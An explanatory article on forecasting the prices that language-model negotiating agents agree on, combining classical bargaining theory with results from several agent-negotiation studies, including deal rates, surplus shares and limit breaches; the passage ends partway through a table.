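# How well designers can predict the terms language-model agents agree to with each other

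## What a designer knows in advance and how a forecast is judged

Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks for people. Firms now use them to bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports, for example, that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. If the supplier also uses an agent, the two programs exchange offers without a person taking part.

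An agent's principal is the person or firm it negotiates for. The agent's designer is whoever chooses its model, writes its instructions and sets its limits before the talks start. In a small business, the principal and the designer may well be the same person. The designer therefore knows the model, the instructions and the worst terms the agent may accept in advance, and sometimes also knows which model the other side uses. A pairing is a particular model as buyer with a particular model as seller, and it is called self-play when both agents run on the same model. How closely do these facts predict the price the agents will agree on?

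### How two agents reach a price

The designer begins by writing instructions in ordinary language. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, a 2024 study at Google, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues gave simple instructions to agents running on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now an old model. The selling agent was told its role, its minimum price and its aim of getting the highest possible price. It could make an offer, accept, reject, counteroffer or end the conversation. Before each reply it wrote down a strategy, which the software removed before passing the message on. The buying agent had matching instructions, with a maximum price and the aim of paying as little as possible. The agents then took turns without human intervention until one of them accepted or walked away.

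Other set-ups also let the agents argue in free prose, where a price may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. To avoid this ambiguity, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, have their agents chat in messages but make binding offers through a separate software command. The agents reach a deal only when one of them accepts such an offer, and the talks fail if either agent quits or ten rounds pass without a deal.

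The same set-up can end differently each time because a language model composes its replies partly at random. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from the possible next tokens according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. Liang and Xu left it at 1.0, the usual default, and ran every condition 15 times with each model. Runs can still differ at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, attributes this remaining variation mainly to server load. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no designer controls. The batch size changes the order in which the machine adds up long lists of rounded numbers, and that order slightly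 affects the sum. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the conversation may then go differently.

Deng and colleagues printed several conversations that ended very differently, although in all of them the seller could go down to $1,000 and the buyer up to $1,100. In one, the seller opened at $2,000, dropped to $1,500, and refused a bid of $1,000 on the ground that it only equalled the minimum. The price ended at $1,100, which gave the seller the whole $100 of possible gain. In another, the seller made the same two opening moves, got the same $1,000 bid a little later, and accepted it on the ground that it met the minimum. Two more conversations ended without a deal, although in both the buyer had bid $1,050, which would have left each side $50 better off. In yet another, the buyer agreed to pay more than $1,100. The researchers picked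 these conversations as illustrations, so they show what can happen from one starting point but not how often each outcome occurs.

### What the limits fix

A side's reservation value is the worst price it may accept. Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. The prices between these limits form the bargaining range, which here is $40 wide. If the seller's minimum were higher than the buyer's maximum, the range would be empty and the agents should not make a deal.

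A side's surplus share is the fraction of the range it gains. At a price of p dollars, the buyer's share is (100 − p)/40 and the seller's is (p − 60)/40, so a sale at $70 gives the buyer 75% and the seller 25%.

The two limits fix only the range, and only if the agents obey them, since each limit is just a sentence in the instructions. In early trials by Deng and colleagues, agents tended to treat the minimum price as a target they could compromise on. The researchers had to repeat in the instructions that the minimum was absolute, and a few agents still compromised on it. A limit breach is an agreement that is worse for an agent's principal than the principal's reservation value.

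Someone who knows only the two limits might forecast the midpoint, $80. If every price from $60 to $100 were equally likely, this forecast would be off by $10 on average and by at most $20. Information about models or instructions improves the forecast to the extent that it brings the average error below that of a forecast based on the limits alone.

The midpoint forecast can be off by more than $10, though. In an experiment in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the range ran from $225,000 to $235,000 and the negotiators could exchange only numbers. Humans settled around the midpoint, but agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini consistently closed at $225,000, the bottom of the range. If agents did the same with the bicycle, every sale would be at $60 and the midpoint forecast would always be $20 too high. Anyone who has watched a few sales can correct for an error that always has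 the same size and direction, but no one can correct in this way for the run-to-run spread, which is how much the agreed terms vary when the same negotiation is repeated with nothing changed.

### Two classical predictions

Economists had exact answers to the question of who gets what long before there were agents to try them on. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences, and looked for an agreement that meets three conditions:

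- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If some of the agreements that the two would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.
- If their positions are mirror images, they gain equally.

Only the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains meets Nash's conditions. For the bicycle, that product is (100 − p)(p − 60), where p is the price. It is 15 × 25 = 375 at $85 and reaches its maximum, 20 × 20 = 400, at $80. Nash's solution is therefore the midpoint, which leaves each side $20 better off. This result depends heavily on the symmetry assumption, and there is no obvious reason to assume that two agents running on different models are equally skilled.

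Nash's argument contains no haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed the haggling itself: two players take turns proposing a division, and every refusal costs time. A discount factor expresses how much the delay hurts. At 0.9, a dollar gained one round later is worth 90 cents now; at 0.4 it is worth 40 cents, so a higher number means a more patient player. If both players know all this, and neither can lean on a threat that it would not carry out, only one outcome is left. The first proposer gets

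(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

of the surplus, where δ1 is the proposer's discount factor and δ2 the responder's, and the responder accepts at once.

Suppose the buyer of the bicycle makes the first offer and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. The buyer's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 52.6%, which is $21.05 of the $40, and the price is $78.95. The seller accepts because waiting would gain nothing. A seller who refuses can propose in the next round and claim the same $21.05, but after the delay this is worth only 0.9 × $21.05 = $18.95, exactly what a price of $78.95 gives the seller today. The buyer therefore has no reason to offer more.

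If the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, the buyer's share falls to 0.1/0.64, or 15.6%, and the price rises to $93.75. The table gives the formula's price for the bicycle at four pairs of discount factors.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Price if the buyer opens | Price if the seller opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $78.95 | $81.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | $89.19 | $92.43 |
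| 0.4 | 0.9 | $93.75 | $97.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | $62.50 | $66.25 |

Under the formula, who makes the first offer changes the split by a few dollars, and patience changes it by about thirty. Liang and Xu wrote these pairs of patience levels into their agents' instructions in their main experiment, but the agents' actual splits departed from the formula.

Most designers will not have such numbers. Deng and colleagues described patience in words, making some agents patient and others "busy" and keen to close quickly. The busy agents settled on prices that favoured the first proposer more, as the theory suggests. The researchers then worked backwards from the prices through Rubinstein's formula and estimated a discount factor of about 0.59 for the patient agents and 0.28 for the busy ones. This is a good check on the theory, but because the discount factors came from the prices, a designer who had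 only the wording would have had no numbers to put into the formula to forecast those prices.

Both predictions assume that each side knows the other's limit, but in most real bargaining the limits are private. The buyer's designer knows the buyer's $100 limit but not the seller's $60 limit, and so cannot work out the midpoint. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when private limits can fall in overlapping intervals, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Each side gains by exaggerating, and this prevents some deals that would have been good for both.

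Their worked example fits the bicycle if each limit was equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The procedure with the highest possible total expected gains then produces a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, the bicycle sells at the midpoint. A rational seller with a $60 minimum asks for $65, a rational buyer with a $100 maximum bids $75, and the bicycle sells for $70. A buyer with an $80 maximum would bid about $61.67, so there would be no sale.

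So perfectly rational bargainers with the same pair of limits can agree on $80, $78.95 or $70, depending on the rules, on what each side knows and, in the $70 case, on what each believes the other's limit might be. A designer can read the rules, but a language model's beliefs, if it can be said to have any, are much harder to determine.

### Four things to forecast

"Predicting the outcome" can mean four things, and information that helps with one may be nearly useless for another. Deng and colleagues' main experiment bears on all four. They varied the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum over ten values each, from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations.

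The agents reached a deal in about 92% of conversations when the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, and in about 5% when no price fit both limits. Someone who knew the two limits could therefore have predicted correctly, more than nine times in ten, whether the agents would reach a deal.

The average terms over many deals were also fairly predictable. Average prices differed from the midpoint of the range by at most about 8.7% of its width, which would be about $3.50 for the bicycle. A firm that buys thousands of similar items cares mostly about this average, since lucky and unlucky purchases largely cancel out.

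The terms of a single deal are harder to predict than the average. The conversations that ended at $1,100 and $1,000 had identical limits and instructions, yet their prices were at opposite ends of the range. A person selling one house gets only one outcome, so a good forecast of the average helps them little.

The last thing to forecast is the chance of a limit breach. When the range is empty, every deal breaches at least one side's limit, so the 5% above is a breach rate. The rate varied across cases. With a buyer's maximum of $1,800 and a seller's minimum of $1,900, the agents struck a deal in four conversations out of ten. Breaches are also hard to forecast from small experiments because most agents commit few of them. An agent that breaches its limit in 18% of negotiations still has about a one in twenty chance of committing no breach in 15 negotiations.

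### Measuring a forecast

The simplest measure for forecasts of a single price is the average error, the mean number of dollars they miss by, whether too high or too low. The $10 figure for the midpoint forecast was an average error.

A forecaster may also give an interval, for example by predicting that 90% of sales will fall between $70 and $90. Coverage is the share of sales that actually fall within the interval. If coverage is 60%, the forecaster was overconfident. Coverage means little without the interval's width, because an interval from $60 to $100 includes every sale within the agents' limits, and the designer learns nothing new from it.

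Researchers often report explained variance, or R², which is the fraction of the variation in outcomes that the known inputs account for. For a forecaster who knows the model and the instructions, R² is the fraction by which the average squared error falls compared with always predicting the overall average price. An R² of 0 means that the knowledge doesn't help, and 1 means that the forecasts are perfect. Between those extremes, the typical error shrinks by a smaller fraction than R² because R² is based on squared errors. If prices have a standard deviation of $10, an R² of 0.5 still leaves errors with a standard deviation of about $7, and an R² of 0.9 leaves about $3. Liang and Xu report their percentages as fractions of only the variation that their experimental design systematically produced. This leaves out variation between repeated runs, so the same input would account for a smaller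 fraction of the variation among single deals.

Much of the evidence about bargaining agents consists of differences between averages, with a test of whether chance could have produced them. Such a difference can be clearly real and still be of little use for forecasting a single deal. Suppose that a firm buys 1,000 bicycles through model A at an average of $78 and 1,000 through model B at an average of $82, and that prices under each model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $8. The $4 gap is about eleven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is worth $4,000 per thousand bicycles. But if we pick one purchase by each model at random, model A's is cheaper only about 64% of the time. Knowing which model bought a bicycle gives an R² of about 6% and reduces the average error of a price forecast by only 20 cents, from $6.58 to $6.38.

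The two kinds of uncertainty look alike on a chart. A 95% confidence interval for model A's average runs from about $77.50 to $78.50, while a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the next single price, runs from about $62 to $94. In an experiment reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw prediction intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the precision of an estimated average with the predictability of individual outcomes. Another 100,000 purchases through model A would narrow the estimate of its average to within a few cents, but the next bicycle could still cost $65 or $90.

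## The Yale tournament: five models, known limits, identical instructions

A designer first chooses the model. Bergemann and colleagues, all at Yale University, ran a tournament to find out how much that choice affects the price. They varied only the models, giving every agent the same instructions and having every pairing bargain over the same goods with the same limits.

### How the tournament worked

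The five models were o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek. Each model bought from all five and sold to all five, including a copy of itself, which makes 25 pairings. Each pairing went through the same 600 listings once, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

The listings came from a catalogue of goods advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads site, or sold on Amazon. Each had a high and a low past price. Craigslist shows only an asking price, so the researchers used that as the high price and half of it as the low. A program then drew the two limits at random. The seller's minimum was equally likely to fall anywhere from 60% to 90% of the low price. The buyer's maximum could fall anywhere from 40% of the low price to a little above the high price. For example, for a Dyson hair dryer with past prices between $365.49 and $429.99,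 the seller's minimum would lie between $219 and $329, and the buyer's maximum between $146 and $436.

Because the buyer's interval starts lower than the seller's, some draws leave no price within both sides' limits. The researchers picked 400 listings with such a price and 200 without.

The researchers knew both limits, but each agent knew only its own. Either agent could look up the item's past prices. The seller always posted an asking price first, and the two then took turns making binding offers for up to ten rounds.

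Besides giving each agent a role and a limit, the instructions advised it to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and walk away from bad terms. They also banned any deal that broke the agent's limit and required the agent to calculate its gain before making or accepting an offer.

Every pairing had the same instructions, goods and limits, so a difference between two pairings' averages must come from the models or from chance, and chance differences mostly cancel out over 400 listings. In an ordinary market, one firm's agent could also pay less than another's because of the advice in its instructions or the goods it happened to buy. The tournament's results still depend on its one set of instructions, because different advice might help one model more than another. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market in which agents traded books for the company's employees, varied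 both models and instructions and found that the model made more difference.

### Who gained how much

The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus in each pairing, in percent, for listings with a bargaining range. The last column gives each model's role score as buyer, which is its average share across the five sellers. The last row gives the role scores as seller. All figures cover only negotiations that ended in a deal.

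| Buyer | Seller: o3 | Seller: Gemini-2.5-Pro | Seller: GPT-4.1 | Seller: Gemini-2.5-Flash | Seller: DeepSeek-V3 | Role score as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 24.3 |
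| Role score as seller | 77.0 | 72.6 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 49.6 | |

o3 came first in both roles and Gemini-2.5-Pro second, but the other three changed places. DeepSeek-V3 was the third-best buyer and the worst seller, while Flash was the worst buyer and practically tied for third as a seller. One overall ranking would therefore mislead a designer who needs an agent for only one of the roles. The price list would not have helped much either, since OpenAI charged the same per token for GPT-4.1 as for o3 (although o3 uses more tokens).

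In the two most extreme results, Flash kept 11.6% of the range when it bought from o3, and o3 kept 61.8% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. For the bicycle with limits of $60 and $100, these shares mean average prices of $95.36 and $75.28, a difference of about $20, or half the range. A designer who knew only the limits would have forecast $80 for both.

Changing the buyer's model from Flash to o3 would lower the price of the bicycle by $9.16 on average, while changing the seller's from DeepSeek-V3 to o3 would raise it by $10.96. The seller's model thus mattered slightly more than the buyer's, and the buyer's designer can't choose it and may not know what it is. A designer who knows both models can closely estimate a pairing's average price from the two role scores alone.

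Sellers took more than half of the range in 20 of the 25 pairings. The buyer's share averaged about 37% across all 25, which corresponds to a price of $85.17 for the bicycle. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the sellers' advantage to the seller's first move, since the asking price gives both agents a high starting point. The size of the advantage depended on the model. In self-play, where neither side has the better model, DeepSeek-V3 split the range almost evenly, but o3 as seller took 67.7% of it against o3 as buyer.

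The seller opened every negotiation, so the tournament can't separate the effect of opening from the effect of being the seller. The past prices may also have favoured sellers. For the hair dryer, the midpoint between the two limits was at most $383, while the middle of its past prices was about $398. If both agents took past prices as a sign of what was fair, they would tend to settle above the midpoint, which favours the seller.

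When a bargaining range existed, the agents reached a deal about 94% of the time. The rate ranged from 83% when Flash bought from Gemini-2.5-Pro to 99.3% when both agents were o3. Although o3 bargained hard, it had the highest deal rate in both roles (98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller). Flash as buyer got the smallest share and reached a deal only 86.4% of the time.

### Opening offers and concessions

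As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its minimum on average, while the other four opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. With a minimum of $60, o3 would ask about $182 for the bicycle and the others between $118 and $128. The models' first bids as buyers differed less, ranging from 34% to 40% below the asking price.

The researchers measured an agent's concessions as the fraction of its remaining room that it gives up per round. A buyer's room is the gap between its last bid and its maximum. Flash gave up an average of 67% of its room per round, and o3 gave up 47%. Suppose each is a buyer with a maximum of $100, has just bid $50, and always concedes at its average rate. After two more bids, Flash would be at about $95 and o3 at about $86. Flash would have only about $5 left to concede, and the seller would have seen how easily it raises its bid.

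As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, at 55% per round. From $182 it would drop to about $115 and then to about $85. GPT-4.1 conceded 52% per round but started from about $124, so two cuts would take it to about $75. o3 opened high enough to make large concessions, which may have helped close the deal, and still end up with the higher price.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to what that buyer is willing to pay. A seller that starts high and comes down in steps can learn from the replies how low it has to go. o3 took 88.4% of the range from Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself.

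A seller could also do well without a high opening. Gemini-2.5-Pro opened at an ordinary 2.06 times its minimum and still got 72.6% as a seller. It conceded the least of the five sellers, 43% per round, and its negotiations were the longest, at about seven rounds. It also had the lowest deal rate of any seller, 91.7%. With only five models, which differ in many other ways, it's hard to know how much of o3's success came from its opening offer. Finding out would require changing the opening while keeping the model the same.

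### Cheap and expensive items

A designer also knows roughly what the item is worth. The researchers sorted the 400 listings by the buyer's maximum into five groups of 80 and compared buyers' shares across the groups. Flash kept 16.7% in the lowest group and 29.5% in the highest, and GPT-4.1 went from 26.1% to 36.9%. o3 stayed between 43.8% and 49.9%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro between 41.6% and 47.6%.

The researchers argue that mistakes matter less when the range is wide. A buyer with a low maximum usually has little room, so if it concedes a few dollars too quickly, it gives up a large part of the range. They also argue that strong models scale their offers to the value of the item. But DeepSeek-V3 was a fairly weak buyer, and its share was about as steady as o3's, staying between 31.6% and 38.0%. As a seller, though, it was the least steady of the five, falling from 54.9% on the listings with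 the lowest seller's minimums to 44.9% on those with the highest.

The averages over five opponents also hide some large shifts. When Flash bought from DeepSeek-V3, its share rose from 19.0% in the lowest group to 48.8% in the highest. On a $40 range, that lowers the price it paid from $92.40 to $80.48. Even o3 was less steady than its average suggests, because its shifts against different sellers partly cancel. Its share fell from 59.7% to 45.4% when it bought from Flash, and rose from 53.7% to 65.2% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since each group held only 80 listings per pairing, but the item's value could well improve a forecast for o3 too if the designer knows which model is selling.

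### Listings on which no deal should happen

The other 200 listings had no price within both agents' limits, so any deal breached a limit. The agents nearly always walked away. Across all 25 pairings, the published rates work out to 63 breaches in 5,000 negotiations, 55 by sellers and 8 by buyers. On the 400 listings with a bargaining range, every model breached its limit less than 1% of the time, whether as buyer or seller.

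However, 50 of the 55 breaches by sellers happened when the buyer was o3:

| Seller facing o3 | Sales below the seller's minimum, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 11.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19 | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0.5% |
| o3 | 0 | 0% |

o3 itself exceeded its own maximum only once in 1,000 such negotiations. Almost all the losses therefore fell on the sellers' principals.

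GPT-4.1's overall breach rate as a seller was 2.3% (23 cases in 1,000). All 23 were against o3, so GPT-4.1 must have had no breaches in its 800 negotiations with the other four buyers, one of which was a copy of itself. A designer who had tested it only against those four could have been 95% confident that its breach rate was below about 0.4%. Against o3 the rate was 11.5%, about thirty times that. Allowing for the small sample of 200 negotiations, the true rate was probably between 8% and 17%. Neither the ban in the instructions nor the required calculation prevented these sales.

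The researchers think that strong opponents pressure weaker sellers into bad deals. If so, strength must mean something other than surplus share. DeepSeek-V3 was the weakest seller by share, yet it sold below its minimum to o3 only once, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, the second strongest, did so seven times. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Pro had a role score almost as high as o3's, but no seller went below its minimum with it on these listings. Role scores are a poor guide to which models will breach a limit, or against which opponents, so a designer would have to test the particular pairing. The researchers don't report how far below their minimums the sellers went, so the losses to their principals could have been trivial or serious.

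### The spread within a pairing

Bergemann and colleagues give averages for every pairing and price group, but no standard deviation or other measure of how much individual deals varied. Their results therefore do not show whether nearly all of Flash's purchases from o3 would end close to $95, or many would end at $85 and many at $100.

The averages are fairly reliable. Even if the shares within a pairing had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over 380 deals would have a standard error of only about 1.3 points, far less than the 50 points between the two extreme pairings. But the accuracy of a forecast for a single bicycle deal depends on the missing figure, the standard deviation within a pairing, which could plausibly be 10 points ($4 on the bicycle) or 25 points ($10). The 25 averages have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so knowing the pairing would give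 an R² of about 64% in the first case and only about 22% in the second.

The original records would show how much shares vary between listings within a pairing, but not how much they would vary if the same negotiation were repeated, because each pairing negotiated each listing only once. If o3 paid a high price for a bicycle and a low price for a lamp, the reason might be the item, the limits or chance.

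### The same model after further training

A firm can download some models and train them further, so a model's name doesn't fully identify it. Bergemann and colleagues did this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first trained each one to imitate transcripts of another model's negotiations. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model bargains repeatedly and a program rewards it for good results. After each stage, they tested both Qwen3 models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3 that they had not bargained against in training.

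In completed deals with GPT-4.1, the larger Qwen3 gained 39.4% of the range as a seller before training and 58.0% after the imitation stage, but its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. If failed talks count as zero, its average gain fell from about 38% of the range to about 29%. A designer who looked only at completed deals would have picked the wrong version. After reinforcement learning, the model gained 40.2% in completed deals and its deal rate was 99%. As a buyer, the larger model gained more after imitation even with failed talks counted as zero.

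The training also affected breaches. On listings with an empty range, the smaller Qwen3 as seller made deals with o3-mini in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the increase to their reward formula. The part of the reward that depended on price was zero whether the model walked away or accepted a loss, so the model had little reason to prefer walking away. The larger Qwen3 stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. A seller's designer who learns only that the other side runs "Qwen3" would therefore not know much about what to expect.

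### Newer models

All five models in the tournament date from 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. Yale still featured the work in a roundup on December 5, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university described it as a study of five leading models, without naming them or saying which did best. The 15,000 negotiations are those from the original tournament, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models.

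Other experiments suggest that the choice of model still matters. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, in bargaining over a single good. Each negotiation was scored by Nash's product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. When both agents knew both limits and could exchange up to six messages, two GPT-6 Sol agents averaged 0.83, while two Grok 4.7 agents with the same instructions averaged 0.17. A low score can come from failed talks or lopsided deals. Because each model bargained with itself, a designer can't tell from these scores which of the two would get the better price from the other.

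In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses and bargained with suppliers over the price of stock. Accepting a supplier's first quote earned a score of 0.50. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored lowest, at 0.596. Average scores differed by 0.204 across the models but by only 0.051 across the six types of supplier, although a model's rank could shift by as many as thirteen places depending on the type of supplier it faced. In the Yale tournament, the opponent mattered slightly more than the buyer's own model. The results probably differ because the Yale sellers ran on different models, while the simulated suppliers differed only in the behaviour template they followed.

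## The Connecticut supply-contract study: setting how patient the agents are

Liang and Xu, at the University of Connecticut, varied one number in their agents' instructions, the discount factor, whereas the Yale researchers gave every agent the same instructions. This number is the agent's prompted patience, and under Rubinstein's formula it should largely decide the split. The study came out in August 2026 and covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. Unlike the Yale tournament, it repeated each negotiation many times under the same conditions.

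### A contract with two numbers

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it to consumers for $60. The two must agree on the number of units and the total payment. Consumer demand averages 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand buyer, each with a standard deviation of 10. Unsold units are worthless. The buyer knows which type it is, but the seller knows only that the two types are equally likely.

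The best quantity equals average demand. At that point one more unit has an even chance of selling for $60, so it brings in $30 on average, which is what it costs to make. A high-demand buyer who takes 80 units can expect to sell about 76 of them, for $4,561. Making the 80 units costs $2,400, which leaves $2,161 to divide. With low demand there is $961 to divide. Each side's reservation value is the payment at which it expects to break even, so for 80 units the high-demand bargaining range runs from $2,400 to $4,561.

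The agents took turns making offers, each with a short message, for up to ten rounds. Their instructions included the profit formulas, both sides' discount factors, and a rule against accepting a contract with a negative expected profit. The instructions also included part of the theory's answer, that whoever proposes gets the larger share, but not which contract to offer.

Four pairs of discount factors, two levels of demand and two possible openers make 16 conditions. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself 15 times in each condition, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The other experiments paired different models or changed some other feature of the game.

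For comparison, Liang and Xu computed what perfectly rational players would do. They used a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs correctly after every offer. The mathematics comes from Feng, Lai and Lu's *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (2015), which solved the game in which the seller opens. Liang and Xu worked out the other case themselves. Rational players would settle in the first or second round, after 1.25 rounds on average.

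The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the main negotiations, though they took 2.98 rounds on average. Anyone who knew the demand, as the buyer's designer might, could forecast the quantity fairly easily. High-demand buyers ordered 74.3 units on average and low-demand buyers 41.0, and the published standard deviations imply that demand explains about 83% of the variation in quantity. The payment, which decides who gains, was much harder to forecast. It averaged about $42 a unit under either level of demand, with a standard deviation of nearly $9, in a range from $30 to the mid-fifties.

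### The pull towards an even split

The table compares the buyer's share of the surplus in the equilibrium with the share the agents agreed on. The last column shows how much individual deals varied, in percentage points.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Agents' average | Standard deviation of single deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% | 34.4 |
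| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% | 33.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% | 37.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% | 30.3 |

The patience set in the prompts clearly affected the average split. Between the two extreme settings, the buyer's average share rose by about 31 points, from 40.2% to 70.9%. With rational players, it would have risen by 78 points. For the bicycle, with limits of $60 and $100, the agents' average shares correspond to prices of $83.92 and $71.64, while the equilibrium shares correspond to $94.76 and $63.44.

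In the second row, lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share, but the average share hardly changed. It fell only when the discount factor was lowered to 0.4. A designer who had tested only 0.9 and 0.4 and drawn a straight line between the results would have predicted too low a share at 0.7.

Liang and Xu describe the pattern as compression towards equal division and report that all nine models showed it. The size of the effect varied widely. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, OpenAI's models gave the buyer 23.4% on average and Google's gave 28.5%, which is 10 to 15 points above the equilibrium. Alibaba's Qwen models gave the buyer 68.3%, which is far from an equal split and almost the same as when both sides were patient. The Qwen models therefore account for more than half of the 27-point gap in the average.

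Individual deals also varied widely, even where the average split was close to half. The standard deviation in all four rows of the table is above 28.9 points, which is what it would be if every split from 0% to 100% were equally likely. It can be this high partly because the figures seem to include loss-making deals, in which one side's share is above 100% and the other's is negative.

The equilibrium is a poor forecast of single deals. It gets the direction of patience's effect right but greatly exaggerates the size. A designer who forecast the equilibrium share for each patience setting would have had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 40 percentage points, compared with about 36 from always forecasting 50%.

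It is unclear why the agents underreact to patience, but Liang and Xu found signs that they rely on rules of thumb. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between the two ideal quantities, whereas a rational seller would design its offer to reveal the buyer's type. GPT-5.2 often reasoned about fair splits in its private notes. Who made the first offer also mattered little, even though the instructions said the proposer had an advantage. Buyers got 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when the seller did.

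### An earlier match with Rubinstein's formula

In 2024, Deng and colleagues had reported a much better fit between agents and theory in the part of their study where both agents knew the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. The researchers held the minimum at $1,000 and raised the maximum in steps to $2,900. Once the maximum reached $2,000, the seller's share settled at around 78% for busy agents and 63% for patient ones. Rubinstein's formula also predicts that the share stays constant as the range widens.

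But this test was easier to pass, because the researchers had estimated the discount factors from the prices themselves. When both sides share a discount factor δ, the formula gives the opener 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, which can be any share from 50% to 100%. Some value of δ would therefore have fit any steady advantage for the opener. Liang and Xu fixed the discount factors in advance, so their results could have differed from the prediction.

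Deng and colleagues also always made both agents patient or both busy. When Liang and Xu made both sides equally patient, their results agreed with theory too, to within a fraction of a point. The large gaps appeared when one side was more patient than the other, a case missing from the earlier study. That study also used a model so old that its results are now mainly of historical interest.

The study also found that the split depended on what each side knew. When busy agents both knew both limits, the seller took 78% of the range on average. When the buyer knew both limits but the seller knew only its own, they split the range about evenly, a change of 28 points. This matters for forecasting because a designer often can't tell how much the other side knows.

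### What 90% of the explained variance amounts to

Liang and Xu call prompted patience the strongest single driver of the split and attribute 90% of the explained variance to it. The figure comes from a regression on the 1,998 main deals in which neither side made a loss. The regression had four inputs:

| Input | R² for the buyer's share | Fraction of explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted patience | 0.138 | 90% |
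| Capability tier of the model | 0.013 | 8% |
| Buyer's demand | 0.003 | 2% |
| Who opens | 0.000 | 0% |
| All four | 0.154 | 100% |

The 90% is 0.138 divided by 0.154. The last row matters more for a forecast. The four inputs together explain about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, so the standard deviation of the forecast errors is √(1 − 0.154), or 92%, of what it would be without them. If shares have a standard deviation of 35.6 points, as they do over all the main deals, knowing all four inputs reduces the standard deviation of the errors to about 32.7 points. For the bicycle, the reduction is from $14.24 to $13.10. Letting the inputs interact, so that patience could matter more for some tiers than others, raised R² by only 0.012.

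Some of the remaining 85% probably reflects which company made each model rather than chance. The regression included a model's tier (flagship, mid-tier or baseline) but not its maker, and the companies' models divided the surplus very differently. The table shows the buyer's average share when each model bargained with itself.

| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% |
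| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 53.9% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51.4% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44.3% |
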